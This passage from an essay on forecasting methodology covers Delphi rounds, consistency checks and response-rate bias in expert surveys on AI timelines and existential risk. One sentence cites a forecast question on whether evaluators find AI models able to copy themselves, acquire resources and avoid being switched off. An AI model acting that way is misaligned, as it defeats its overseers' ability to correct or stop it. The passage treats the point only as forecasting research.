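The nine-point gap arises because the expert who is more confident in undisturbed science is also more confident that it would lead to HLMI. The facilitator can avoid the gap by averaging the experts' probabilities of complete outcomes, such as "undisturbed science and HLMI by 2050", and calculating the conditional forecast from those averages. This gives a 65% chance of HLMI given undisturbed science and keeps the overall forecast at 47%.

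Another option is to normalize the medians by multiplying them all by the same number so that they add up to 100%. In the scenario example, each 20% becomes 33.3%. This fixes the total but can create a conflict with the median for another question. If the survey also asks for the chance that progress is at least moderate, experts F, G and H should answer 30%, 90% and 80%, with a median of 80%, but the normalized medians imply 67%.

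Both the means and the normalized medians make it look as if the experts consider the three scenarios equally likely, although each expert strongly favors one. Showing the experts each other's full distributions avoids this. Expert F would see from the rows for G and H that one colleague puts 70% on moderate progress and the other puts 70% on rapid progress. F could adopt either row and still have a coherent forecast. This works well for three experts and perhaps for 20. For hundreds, the facilitator could show a few complete answers that represent the main camps, each with its reasons.

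None of these repairs prevents an expert from giving new answers that conflict, so each round needs its own consistency check. The field has long known that linked probabilities can conflict. Dalkey's chapter on cross-impact analysis in Linstone and Turoff's collection, a method that estimates how one event would change the probability of another, includes a section on resolving inconsistencies. Rowe and Wright recommend showing forecasters where their probabilities conflict and letting them fix them interactively. They cite an experiment in which most untrained people gave probabilities that added up to 100% when there were two possible outcomes, but more people exceeded 100% as the number of outcomes grew. The check is therefore most needed for long lists of scenarios.

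The consistency check should run after experts answer each round and before the facilitator calculates the summary, so that fewer contradictory forecasts enter the feedback. Experts should see only their own conflicts. If they learned that most of the panel had resolved the same conflict by raising their FAOL forecasts, it would be hard to tell whether an expert who did the same was correcting an error or conforming.

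### Evidence on accuracy

Research on Delphi has mostly asked whether it makes groups more accurate. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright count 12 studies that favor Delphi over averaging separate or first-round answers, two that favor averaging and two ties. They also count five studies that favor Delphi over ordinary group meetings, one that favors meetings and two ties. They find no consistent evidence that Delphi is better than other structured ways of combining opinions.

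In their 2001 chapter, Rowe and Wright classify only five of those 12 studies as showing significant improvement over rounds, and two of the five may have analyzed the same data. In the other seven, the advantage appeared only under some conditions, appeared on most but not all comparisons, or was not statistically significant. A count of studies also doesn't show how much accuracy improved. In one of the two unfavorable studies, the final Delphi answers were worse than the first-round answers on seven of eight questions.

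Many of the participants were students, often answering questions such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. Expertise seems to affect whether rounds improve accuracy. In a study Rowe and Wright describe, staff at a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on other questions. AI researchers know the field, but nobody has a record of correctly dating events like HLMI, so it isn't clear which of these results applies to them.

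Another study they cite found that Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. That difference loosely resembles the one between fixed-probability and fixed-year questions. If a questionnaire used both formats, feedback might change the answers to each differently, which could widen or narrow the gap between them.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDEA in natural resource management. The group's pooled judgments were almost always better than individual ones. The second round helped remove ambiguity from the questions and further improved the estimates. Averaging explains why groups beat individuals, so the second-round result is better evidence of the discussion's effect. Removing ambiguity is also the benefit most relevant to inconsistency.

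### Reasons and statistics

Better answers in the second round don't prove that the feedback helped, because people may improve just by thinking again. Some experiments have therefore included a control group that answered repeatedly without seeing anyone else's answers. According to Rowe and Wright, those comparisons suggest that feedback is unnecessary or even harmful. But most of the feedback consisted only of means or medians.

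Their own 1996 experiment tested these possibilities separately. One group answered again without feedback, another saw the group's means and medians, and a third saw other people's reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. People in that group changed their forecasts less readily, but when they did, they tended to move toward the truth. The other two groups made larger changes, which didn't tend to improve accuracy.

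An older experiment, reported by Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) in *The Delphi Method, IV*, supports this. Two groups answered 20 general knowledge questions and revised their answers after feedback. Giving people individual percentiles was no better than giving them the group's median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles produced a statistically significant improvement, so people evidently gained more from new information than from more detail about others' guesses.

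For HLMI and FAOL, the most useful fact a facilitator could return with the summary might be that the HLMI definition covers every task, although experts might take this as a hint to change their answers. A reason in another expert's words carries less of the researcher's authority and gives the other experts an argument they can reject. An expert who sees only that the median for FAOL is 50% can't tell whether the others thought about robots, employers or a different definition.

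Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking all panelists for their reasons, because people can reach similar forecasts for different reasons. They note that researchers still need to compare this with asking only the panelists with the most extreme forecasts.

### Conformity and false consensus

Critics have long suspected that Delphi produces agreement by social pressure. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and his *Delphi Critique* calls the process "manipulated group suggestion". The classical rules partly support this charge. In the version described in Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), experts whose answers fall outside the middle half have to defend or reconsider them. An expert can avoid this by moving closer to the median, and someone who agrees with the majority for no good reason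 never has to explain why.

Defenders reply that anonymity removes the worst pressures, because participants don't know which answer came from a famous professor and can change their minds without losing face. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) found that anonymous feedback more often improved a group's estimates, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse. But participants still see the group's median, and in the same experiments, how much they changed their answers depended on how far they had been from it. This pull toward the median improves accuracy if the people far from it know less than the others, and reduces accuracy if they know more.

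The title of Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, describes a danger for anonymous groups that repeatedly revise their answers after statistical feedback. A forecast can be tricky in this sense if most experts overlook the same thing. If four out of five overlook the link between HLMI and FAOL, the median shown to the fifth reflects their mistake. Sharing reasons protects against this better than anonymity does, because one expert who sees the link can explain it to the rest.

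Dayé (2018) argues that treating convergence as consensus appears unjustified in most current uses of Delphi. Some experts may have changed their minds, while others may have got tired of defending an unusual answer. Researchers can reduce the risk of misreading by publishing the spread of first-round answers beside the final one, along with the reasons people gave for changing. In the bomb experiment, a reader who saw only the final range of 167 to 360 would have greatly underestimated how uncertain the experts were at the start.

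### Measuring consistency across rounds

The studies in Rowe and Wright's tally compare the accuracy or quality of estimates, so they don't show whether individuals become more coherent over rounds. Without help, people would probably repeat many of their contradictions, because they tend to give similar estimates when asked again. Rowe and Wright cite a review of studies in which people directly estimated the same probabilities twice. The correlations between the two sets were above 0.88, except in one study that asked students for odds.

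A Delphi team that keeps each expert's answers from every round could measure how the rounds affect inconsistency without collecting more data. For HLMI and FAOL, it would calculate each expert's probability gap in each round and report it beside the spread of opinion. It should also count repaired conflicts and new conflicts separately. Suppose 40 of 100 experts are inconsistent in the first round, 15 of them repair the conflict, and 12 others become inconsistent. The total falls only from 40 to 37, although 27 experts changed status.

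To find out what causes the repairs, researchers could randomly assign panels to one of four versions: answering again without feedback, seeing medians, seeing reasons, or seeing reasons along with a private consistency check. They would have to randomize whole panels because members influence each other. With 300 experts in panels of 15, each version would have five panels, which could be too few to detect a moderate effect. Panels of five would allow 15 panels per version, but each expert would read fewer reasons.

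## AI forecasts made in several rounds

Researchers have used the Delphi method to forecast machine intelligence since the 1960s. In a 1964 RAND study, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked panels of experts when various developments would happen, including a machine able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Between rounds, the experts saw the spread of the panel's dates for each development. They could compare their dates with their colleagues' dates, but the summary didn't show whether their own dates for related developments were consistent.

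A 2025 review by Alon and colleagues covers 13 later Delphi studies of AI. Some Delphi studies don't ask for dates or probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for example, used the method to choose research topics. They first asked 15 experts four open questions, such as which questions about AI progress researchers should prioritize. The facilitators removed duplicates, grouped the suggestions by theme and sent a summary back for comment. Twelve of the experts then rated the items, each only once, so the results can't show whether feedback makes experts more or less consistent.

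The resulting research agenda gives high priority to validating forecasts when only some of the outcomes are known. Consistency checks can help because they can already reveal a contradiction between forecasts for 2060 and 2100. The agenda also concludes that statistical techniques seem more promising than judgment, but that combining the two can help.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has asked panels of computer scientists whether current AI could answer questions from its test of adult skills. These ratings concern the present, so researchers can check them by giving the same questions to an AI system.

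Some researchers have also simulated a Delphi by having language models play the experts. This may help a team try out its questions before a real survey, but it doesn't test whether real experts' answers are coherent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave participants much more to react to than a median and two quartiles. FRI ran it from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI and other threats to humanity. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, describes four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

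1. Participants made their own forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the two kinds of team, and participants revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and participants could update once more.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total. They didn't have to agree on a team forecast. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they resubmitted individual forecasts after the debate between superforecasters and experts.

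Like a Delphi, the XPT started with independent forecasts and then showed participants what others thought, but participants also argued with each other directly, as in the IDEA protocol. To encourage persuasive arguments, FRI gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. FRI also tested bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, because waiting until 2100 to reward the best forecasts of extinction would be impractical.

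Neither reward depended on whether a participant's own answers were consistent. A person could write a persuasive argument about AI, predict everyone else's forecasts well and still give human extinction from any cause a lower probability than human extinction caused by AI.

### How far the forecasts moved

The tournament changed few minds. Karger gives these figures for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

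| | First stage | End of the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The difference in points between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts halved, but only because the experts lowered theirs. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which by itself would have widened the difference. If the two groups had persuaded each other, the superforecasters' figure should have risen. Karger says persuasion had little net effect and suggests that news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured the experts. Some experts also left before the end, so the change may partly reflect who stayed.

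Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This mistake about other people's beliefs doesn't make anyone's own forecasts incoherent.

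Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. The same person found other people's notes hasty and hard to read, and never got to know their teammates, about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

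These are the recollections of a few people, but they suggest why several rounds might do little to improve consistency. Someone who needs their notes to remember one forecast is unlikely to notice that it conflicts with another they made a month earlier. Their team would catch the conflict only if it discussed both forecasts together or if one teammate read both and noticed.

### Definitions before debate

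FRI tried to remove one source of false contradictions by defining its terms before the tournament began. Karger says the researchers spent about six months on definitions and wrote three pages on what they meant by an existential catastrophe caused by AI. AI Impacts' definitions of HLMI and FAOL are only a few sentences each.

Short definitions are easy to misread, even for people who study forecasts professionally. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Language models wrote most of the paper's first draft, which the team then checked and revised. If the misreading survived their review, some busy survey respondents probably make it too.

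Participants may not read long definitions closely. To bring out different readings, a facilitator could start the discussion of HLMI and FAOL by asking everyone to name one thing that would count as HLMI but not as FAOL. If occupations are bundles of tasks, no such thing should exist under AI Impacts' definitions, so any example would show how a participant's reading differs from those definitions.

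### Contradictions that the tournament could reveal

All XPT participants answered questions about extinction and about catastrophe, which FRI defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 and for separate causes such as AI and nuclear war. They also answered a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. Many of a person's answers therefore constrained each other.

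Most of the rules are familiar from the AI Impacts survey, but the XPT also allows a check that AI Impacts' questions don't, because it covers both the total risk of extinction and the risk from each cause. If the causes leave nothing out, then

max P(cause) ≤ P(extinction from any cause) ≤ sum of all P(cause).

The total has to be at least as large as the largest single risk and no larger than the sum of the individual risks. It would equal the sum only if no two causes could both be responsible.

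Readers discussing FRI's announcement quote the superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. These add up to 0.464%, while the median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians for separate questions don't have to fit together, so these figures don't show how any one superforecaster divided the risk among causes. A person who gave exactly these four answers would have to put at least 0.536% on other causes, such as asteroids, natural pandemics or something nobody has thought of, which is more than they put on AI. That would be a surprising view for someone who ranked AI as the biggest of the named risks. FRI could find out whether any superforecaster held it by adding up each person's own answers.

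FRI's announcement and later summaries of the tournament don't describe checking a participant's answers against each other or asking participants to resolve conflicts. These are short accounts of a study whose full report runs to 754 pages, so the tournament may have included such a check. If it did, the most useful result to publish would be the number of contradictions at each stage. Researchers could calculate this now from the forecasts participants gave at every stage, even if nobody told participants about their contradictions.

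### The same people, two answers

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public about the same risks. As discussed earlier, answers given with and without example odds differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. In the interview, Karger says the researchers went back to people who had already answered. Some people therefore gave both answers, so the difference was not only between two groups.

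The group's median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was initially 2%. After the researchers showed them eight or ten known probabilities of unlikely events, it fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. Their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

The two answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because people saw new information before giving the second one and may have changed their minds. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one left. This suggests that they meant "very unlikely" both times and used whatever number was on the list to express it.

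The researchers could usefully have added a reconciliation question that showed people their estimates of 2% and one in 30 million side by side and asked which was closer to what they believed. Learning that someone rejected both would have been more informative than either estimate.

Karger says FRI had not yet tried the example odds with experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an extinction forecast by a factor of 600.

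### Accuracy so far

Some of the XPT's short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Participants underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

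The group's median forecasts were more accurate than individual ones by about one standard deviation. That supports combining forecasts, but the analysis doesn't show whether people became more accurate from one stage to the next. Comparing first-stage and final forecasts on the 38 questions would test whether the debate helped. Researchers could also check whether participants who contradicted themselves less were more accurate. This matters because most arguments for consistency checks depend on coherence and accuracy being at least somewhat correlated.

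Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so it can't yet show whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts about extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as the best guide to future biological catastrophes, but its results depend heavily on which group's figures it uses.

### Longer debate between people who disagree

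After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a more focused debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which involved 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Karger says the concerned group put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood each other's arguments well by the end, but their forecasts hardly converged.

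FRI also asked how participants would change their forecasts if certain things happened by 2030. This makes it possible to compare conditional and unconditional forecasts. The skeptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, their forecast of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 1%. By the weighted-average rule, their forecast if it didn't happen must be

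(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 ≈ 0.091%.

The skeptics' figures are therefore coherent as one person's beliefs, as long as that person would lower the forecast very slightly if 2030 passed without such a finding. The calculation also shows why the disagreement is hard to resolve by waiting, since the skeptics' forecast barely moves in the outcome they consider 99% likely. Karger says that even the best short-run question would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

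The skeptics' 30% forecast of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years is consistent with their forecast of extinction by 2100, although it is 300 times as high. The longer question covers nine more centuries and also includes disasters that kill half of humanity or more without causing extinction. Its probability must therefore be higher, but the rules of probability don't determine by how much. The concerned group gave 40% on the same question, so the two sides disagreed much more about when AI becomes dangerous than about whether it does. Overlapping questions can reveal agreement between groups as well as contradictions.

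### LEAP and repeated questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), has asked experts, superforecasters and the public about AI since 2025. Most waves cover new subjects, such as robotics or security. Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

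Panelists forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They gave a probability for each level of a scale on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Some individual forecasts moved more than these averages suggest, and in both directions. FRI reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much. Some of them had presumably learned something in the nine months between the waves. Others may have had no firm view and would have answered differently after a week. To distinguish the two, FRI could ask a random subset of panelists the same question again within a few weeks, before there is much news.

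LEAP is better described as a panel survey with some repeated questions than as a Delphi, which would also need feedback between rounds. In its account of Wave 8, FRI doesn't mention showing panelists their own earlier answers or the group's, and it presents the changes in answers as updates over time. FRI publishes the results of each wave, so some panelists may have read them, but this feedback is uncontrolled and reaches only those who look for it.

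In its account, FRI also doesn't say whether the survey software compared a panelist's answers with each other. Some Wave 8 questions would allow this comparison. Two of them concerned the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. Panelists forecast the record for the end of 2026 and the year it would reach eight hours. The third column in the table is calculated by assuming that progress continues at the pace each group's 2026 forecast implies.

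| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Eight hours if that pace continues | Median date given for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

The public's medians imply that the record would double in about eight months and then take more than ten years to grow by a factor of 2.7. This breaks a soft expectation rather than a strict rule, since progress could slow sharply. The medians also may not match any one person's answers. But a survey could calculate the third column for each panelist and ask whether they expect such a slowdown. People who find exponential growth unintuitive might then move their eight-hour date much earlier, while those who expect a slowdown could explain why.

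On May 8, three days before the wave closed, an AI model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panelists who answered after that may have known that the record had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year. A difference between early and late respondents could therefore reflect this news instead of their views on AI.

### A date that assumes the event happens

LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) uses a small question tree. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much as human labor. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave dates, assuming this happens.

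The median expert gave an 80% probability, with a 50% date of 2050. It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but for someone who gave exactly these answers, the unconditional chance is lower:

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

The 75% date was 2065, which corresponds to an unconditional chance of 60%. This person therefore gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s.

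The tree prevents panelists from giving a date that conflicts with their own probability that AGI never arrives. But the date is conditional on AGI arriving, so people can easily misquote it. The software could show panelists the combined probability, such as "Your answers imply a 40% chance by 2050", before they move on. FRI could also publish this probability beside the conditional dates.

### Vote shares and probabilities

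The AGI question and the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 both depend on what LEAP's panelists will agree on. For the progress question, FRI asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. The average answers, including the 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress mentioned earlier, are therefore expected vote shares. FRI's wording led to a dispute over whether to describe them as the probabilities that experts give to the scenarios.

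The distinction between a scenario's expected vote share and its probability of winning the most votes became important in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues showed respondents LEAP's average expected vote shares when asking for this probability: 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid.

A scenario's expected vote share is its average share over all the ways the vote might go, while its probability of winning depends on how often it comes first. Beliefs with the same expected shares can therefore have very different probabilities of winning, as in these four invented examples, which all give expected shares of 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%.

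| What a respondent expects | Slow wins | Moderate wins | Rapid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The votes will split exactly 29.8/47.9/22.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The panel will be unanimous, but nobody knows for which scenario | 29.8% | 47.9% | 22.3% |
| The winner will get 55%, with most of the other votes going to the nearest scenario | 25% | 59% | 16% |
| Moderate will get 47.9%, and either slow or rapid will get all the rest | 57% | 0% | 43% |

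For the third row, the votes are 55/38/7 if slow wins, 25/55/20 if moderate wins and 8/37/55 if rapid wins. The last row is far-fetched, but it shows that readers can't even tell from the shares alone which scenario is most likely to win. In the second row, the shares equal the probabilities of winning only because the whole panel votes the same way. Some disagreement among panelists seems much more likely with scenarios this long and detailed.

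Respondents who saw the LEAP figures could therefore mistake the vote shares for probabilities of winning, or move their own answers toward the figures without thinking about what the figures measured. The economists didn't simply copy them. The weighted average in the earlier unemployment example implies that they gave slow progress an average probability of roughly 40%, compared with the LEAP figure of 29.8%. They might have given it a higher probability if they hadn't seen that figure, but the survey had no group that answered without the figures.

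Any such anchoring would affect the scenario probabilities and the weighted averages calculated from them. It would have little direct effect on the exclusions, because the range check doesn't use the scenario probabilities.

Respondents saw feedback from another panel, LEAP, which had answered a different question, whereas Delphi participants at least see answers to the same question they were asked. The researchers could have done the same by asking respondents for their own expected vote shares, then showing them LEAP's, and then asking how likely each scenario was to win. Respondents who gave 30%, 48% and 22% as both vote shares and probabilities of winning would have been consistent only if they expected the panel to be close to unanimous, and the survey could have asked them whether they did.

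## What the designs cost in time, response rates and dropout

An overlapping question takes a few minutes to answer, a reconciliation screen takes longer, and a tournament with several stages can take months. Some experts will decline a demanding survey, quit partway or skip the next round. If their views differ from those of the people who stay, each person's answers will be more consistent but the survey will represent the group less accurately.

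### What AI surveys asked of people

The table's figures for the AI Impacts surveys and for the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues come from Grace and colleagues. The figures for the economic survey come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, those for LEAP from Murphy and colleagues, and those for the XPT from the Forecasting Research Institute. The table covers only experts, except that the XPT figure includes superforecasters. A dash marks a missing figure.

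| Survey | Invited | Finished | Time | Pay | Rounds | Dropout | Designs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2022 | About 4,300 | 536 (12%) | – | – | 1 | 27% of those who started | Exclusion of falling probabilities |
| AI Impacts 2023 | 18,459 | 2,650 (14%) | 16 minutes (estimated median) | $50 | 1 | 5% of those who started | Exclusion of falling probabilities |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 took part (20%) | – | – | 1 | – | Repeated questions for some 2016 respondents |
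| Economic survey, 2025–26 | 4,866 | 147 (3.0%) | 8 hours (average) | $100 an hour for 5 to 10 hours | 1, plus follow-up | – | Overlapping questions, follow-up e-mails, exclusion |
| XPT, 2022 | – | 169 took part | June to October | Included prizes | 4 stages | – | Overlapping questions, feedback, debate |
| LEAP, waves 1–3 | 4,013 | 280 finished at least one wave (7%) | 44 minutes a wave (median) | $167 a wave | 3 waves | 23% fewer completions in wave 2, then 4% fewer in wave 3 | Percentiles, allocation of 100% |

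The surveys differed in their invitation lists, topics, pay and length as well as their consistency checks, so the table can't isolate the effect of the checks on the economic survey's 3%.

Response rates depend heavily on who is invited. The economic survey's researchers invited about 2,200 people from AI companies (before removing duplicates), many of them from startups, and 30 finished, or about 1.4%. About 4.5% of the AI policy researchers finished, for the same hourly pay. In LEAP, 3.5% of the people on the industry list took part, compared with 11% of those on the policy list. Larger lists also tend to have lower response rates. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's *Online Survey Response Rates and Times* (2003), in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

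Pay doesn't rise in proportion to survey length, either. AI Impacts paid $50 for 16 minutes, or about $190 an hour, and LEAP paid about $230 an hour. The economic survey took by far the longest and paid the least per hour.

Dropout rates also depend on when the count begins. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything. Counting them as dropouts raises the share who failed to finish from 5% to 19%. A researcher testing whether an opening page about consistency puts people off would have to count those who leave before answering, since they would include the people the page drove away.

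In the economic survey, the $50 bonus for reviewing flagged answers equaled half an hour's pay at the experts' normal rate, which suggests that follow-up added little to a survey that took eight hours. The scenario forecasts probably took much more time than the review, but the researchers wanted those forecasts anyway, so checking them for contradictions required little extra time. If a survey added the same questions only to look for contradictions, all the time experts spent answering them would count as time spent on the check.

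### Experiments on length and pay

Better evidence on burden comes from experiments that change one feature at a time. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told potential respondents that a general web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Fewer people started and finished the survey when the announced time was longer. They also put blocks of questions in random order, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. Answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform.

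The respondents weren't AI experts, and the effect may differ in size for researchers who find the topic interesting. But the results suggest that fewer people will start if the announced time includes the consistency checks. If it doesn't, respondents will reach the last questions later than they expected and may answer them carelessly.

Careless answers can also distort the checks. If the HLMI question comes early and the FAOL question comes an hour later, a conflict between the answers may show only that the respondent was tired by then. A tired respondent can also appear consistent, since entering 50% for everything passes the HLMI and FAOL check.

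In 2023, AI Impacts tested whether offering AI researchers payment affected response rates. It used two pilot groups, each with 5% of the collected e-mail addresses, or about 1,000 people. It offered one group $50 or an equivalent charitable donation and the other nothing. Grace and colleagues report that the paid group had "substantially higher response rates", but they don't give the rates. AI Impacts then offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid group.

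The pilot shows that payment can get AI researchers to take a short survey. It compared only $50 with nothing, so it doesn't show how much they would want for a long one. Someone who accepts $50 for a quarter of an hour may still refuse $800 for a working day, especially if they earn far more than that.

Pay may also change who responds. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* (Marinescu and colleagues, 2021) found that voluntary employer reviews differed from required ones, and that fairly high payments reduced the difference. People with strong opinions are often more willing to write a review unpaid than people with moderate opinions. The same could be true of forecasts about AI, though reviewing an employer is only loosely comparable.

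No known AI expert survey has randomly varied the number of consistency checks to measure their effect on participation. A pilot like the one for pay could do this. One group's invitation would describe a 15-minute survey, and the other's the same survey plus 15 minutes of checks. With 1,000 people in each group, the researchers could probably detect a fall in the response rate from 15% to about 11%. A third group, invited to the same survey plus 15 minutes of ordinary questions, would show whether experts dislike the checks in particular or just the extra time.

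### Losing people between rounds

Experts have another chance to drop out of a Delphi after each round. The Delphi on research topics lost three of its 15 experts (20%) before the ratings. Rowe and Wright suggest three rounds. If a survey lost 20% of its remaining panel after each round, 64% of the original experts would be left for the third.

Losses needn't continue at the same rate. In LEAP, expert completions fell by 23% between the first and second waves but by only 4% between the second and third, perhaps because people who dislike this kind of survey leave early. This second drop ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy experts.

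If a survey asks about HLMI in its first round and FAOL in its second, and 23% of respondents drop out in between, researchers can compare the two answers for at most 77% of the original respondents. Asking both questions in the same round avoids that loss. If they have to be in different rounds, the second and third are a better choice than the first and second.

Dropout can also look like a gain in consistency. Suppose 40 of 100 experts contradict themselves in the first round. If 20 of them leave and everyone else stays, the inconsistent share falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has corrected anything. To avoid mistaking this for learning, researchers should compare rounds using only people who answered both, and report the first-round answers of those who left.

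### From low participation to bias

A low response rate doesn't by itself make a survey biased. If r is the share of invited people who respond, the bias in the average answer is

bias = (1 − r) × (average of respondents − average of nonrespondents).

Suppose respondents give HLMI by 2046 an average chance 10 percentage points higher than nonrespondents would have given. With a 15% response rate, the survey's average is 8.5 points too high. With 3%, it is 9.7 points too high. So a fall from 15% to 3% adds only 1.2 points of error if the two groups differ as much as before. But a more demanding survey could increase the difference between them, since a person willing to spend eight hours thinking about AI may well expect more from it than a colleague who isn't.

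Nobody knows what the nonrespondents would have forecast, but researchers can look up their careers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the 69 economists in the final sample with all the economists in the sampling frame.

| Characteristic | Final sample | Sampling frame |
|---|---|---|
| At least 21 years of experience | 26% | 57% |
| In North America | 35% | 55% |
| In Europe | 60% | 41% |
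| At least one article in a top-five economics journal | 37% | 56% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |
| Invited as well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates | 3% | 11% |

Senior economists, whose time is probably the most expensive, were the hardest to recruit. Karger and colleagues partly corrected for this by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights to match the invited population on one characteristic at a time, repeating until the sample matches on all of them. They used only experience and continent because the sample was too small for more characteristics. The largest weight was almost 13 times the smallest.

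The next table shows how much reweighting changed the economists' medians for 2050. The last column shows the combined effect of the follow-up e-mails and the exclusions for comparison.

| Economists' median for 2050 | Before reweighting | After reweighting | Change from reweighting | Change from follow-up and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GDP growth, rapid progress | 4.0% | 3.5% | −0.5 points | 0 |
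| Labor force participation, overall | 60.0% | 58.3% | −1.7 points | −0.5 points |
| Labor force participation, rapid progress | 58.0% | 55.0% | −3.0 points | −0.5 points |

For these forecasts, the makeup of the sample mattered more than correcting people's answers. Karger and colleagues call the effects of reweighting "minimal" in one place, but moderate to large for labor force participation in another. They correctly add that even the larger changes are well within the economists' uncertainty. But a survey team choosing between paying for more consistency checks and paying for more senior economists should probably look at this table first.

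Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. If sₖ is the share of the sample in group k and fₖ is that group's share of the sampling frame, the weighted sample is worth about as much as an unweighted sample of

n / Σ (fₖ² / sₖ).

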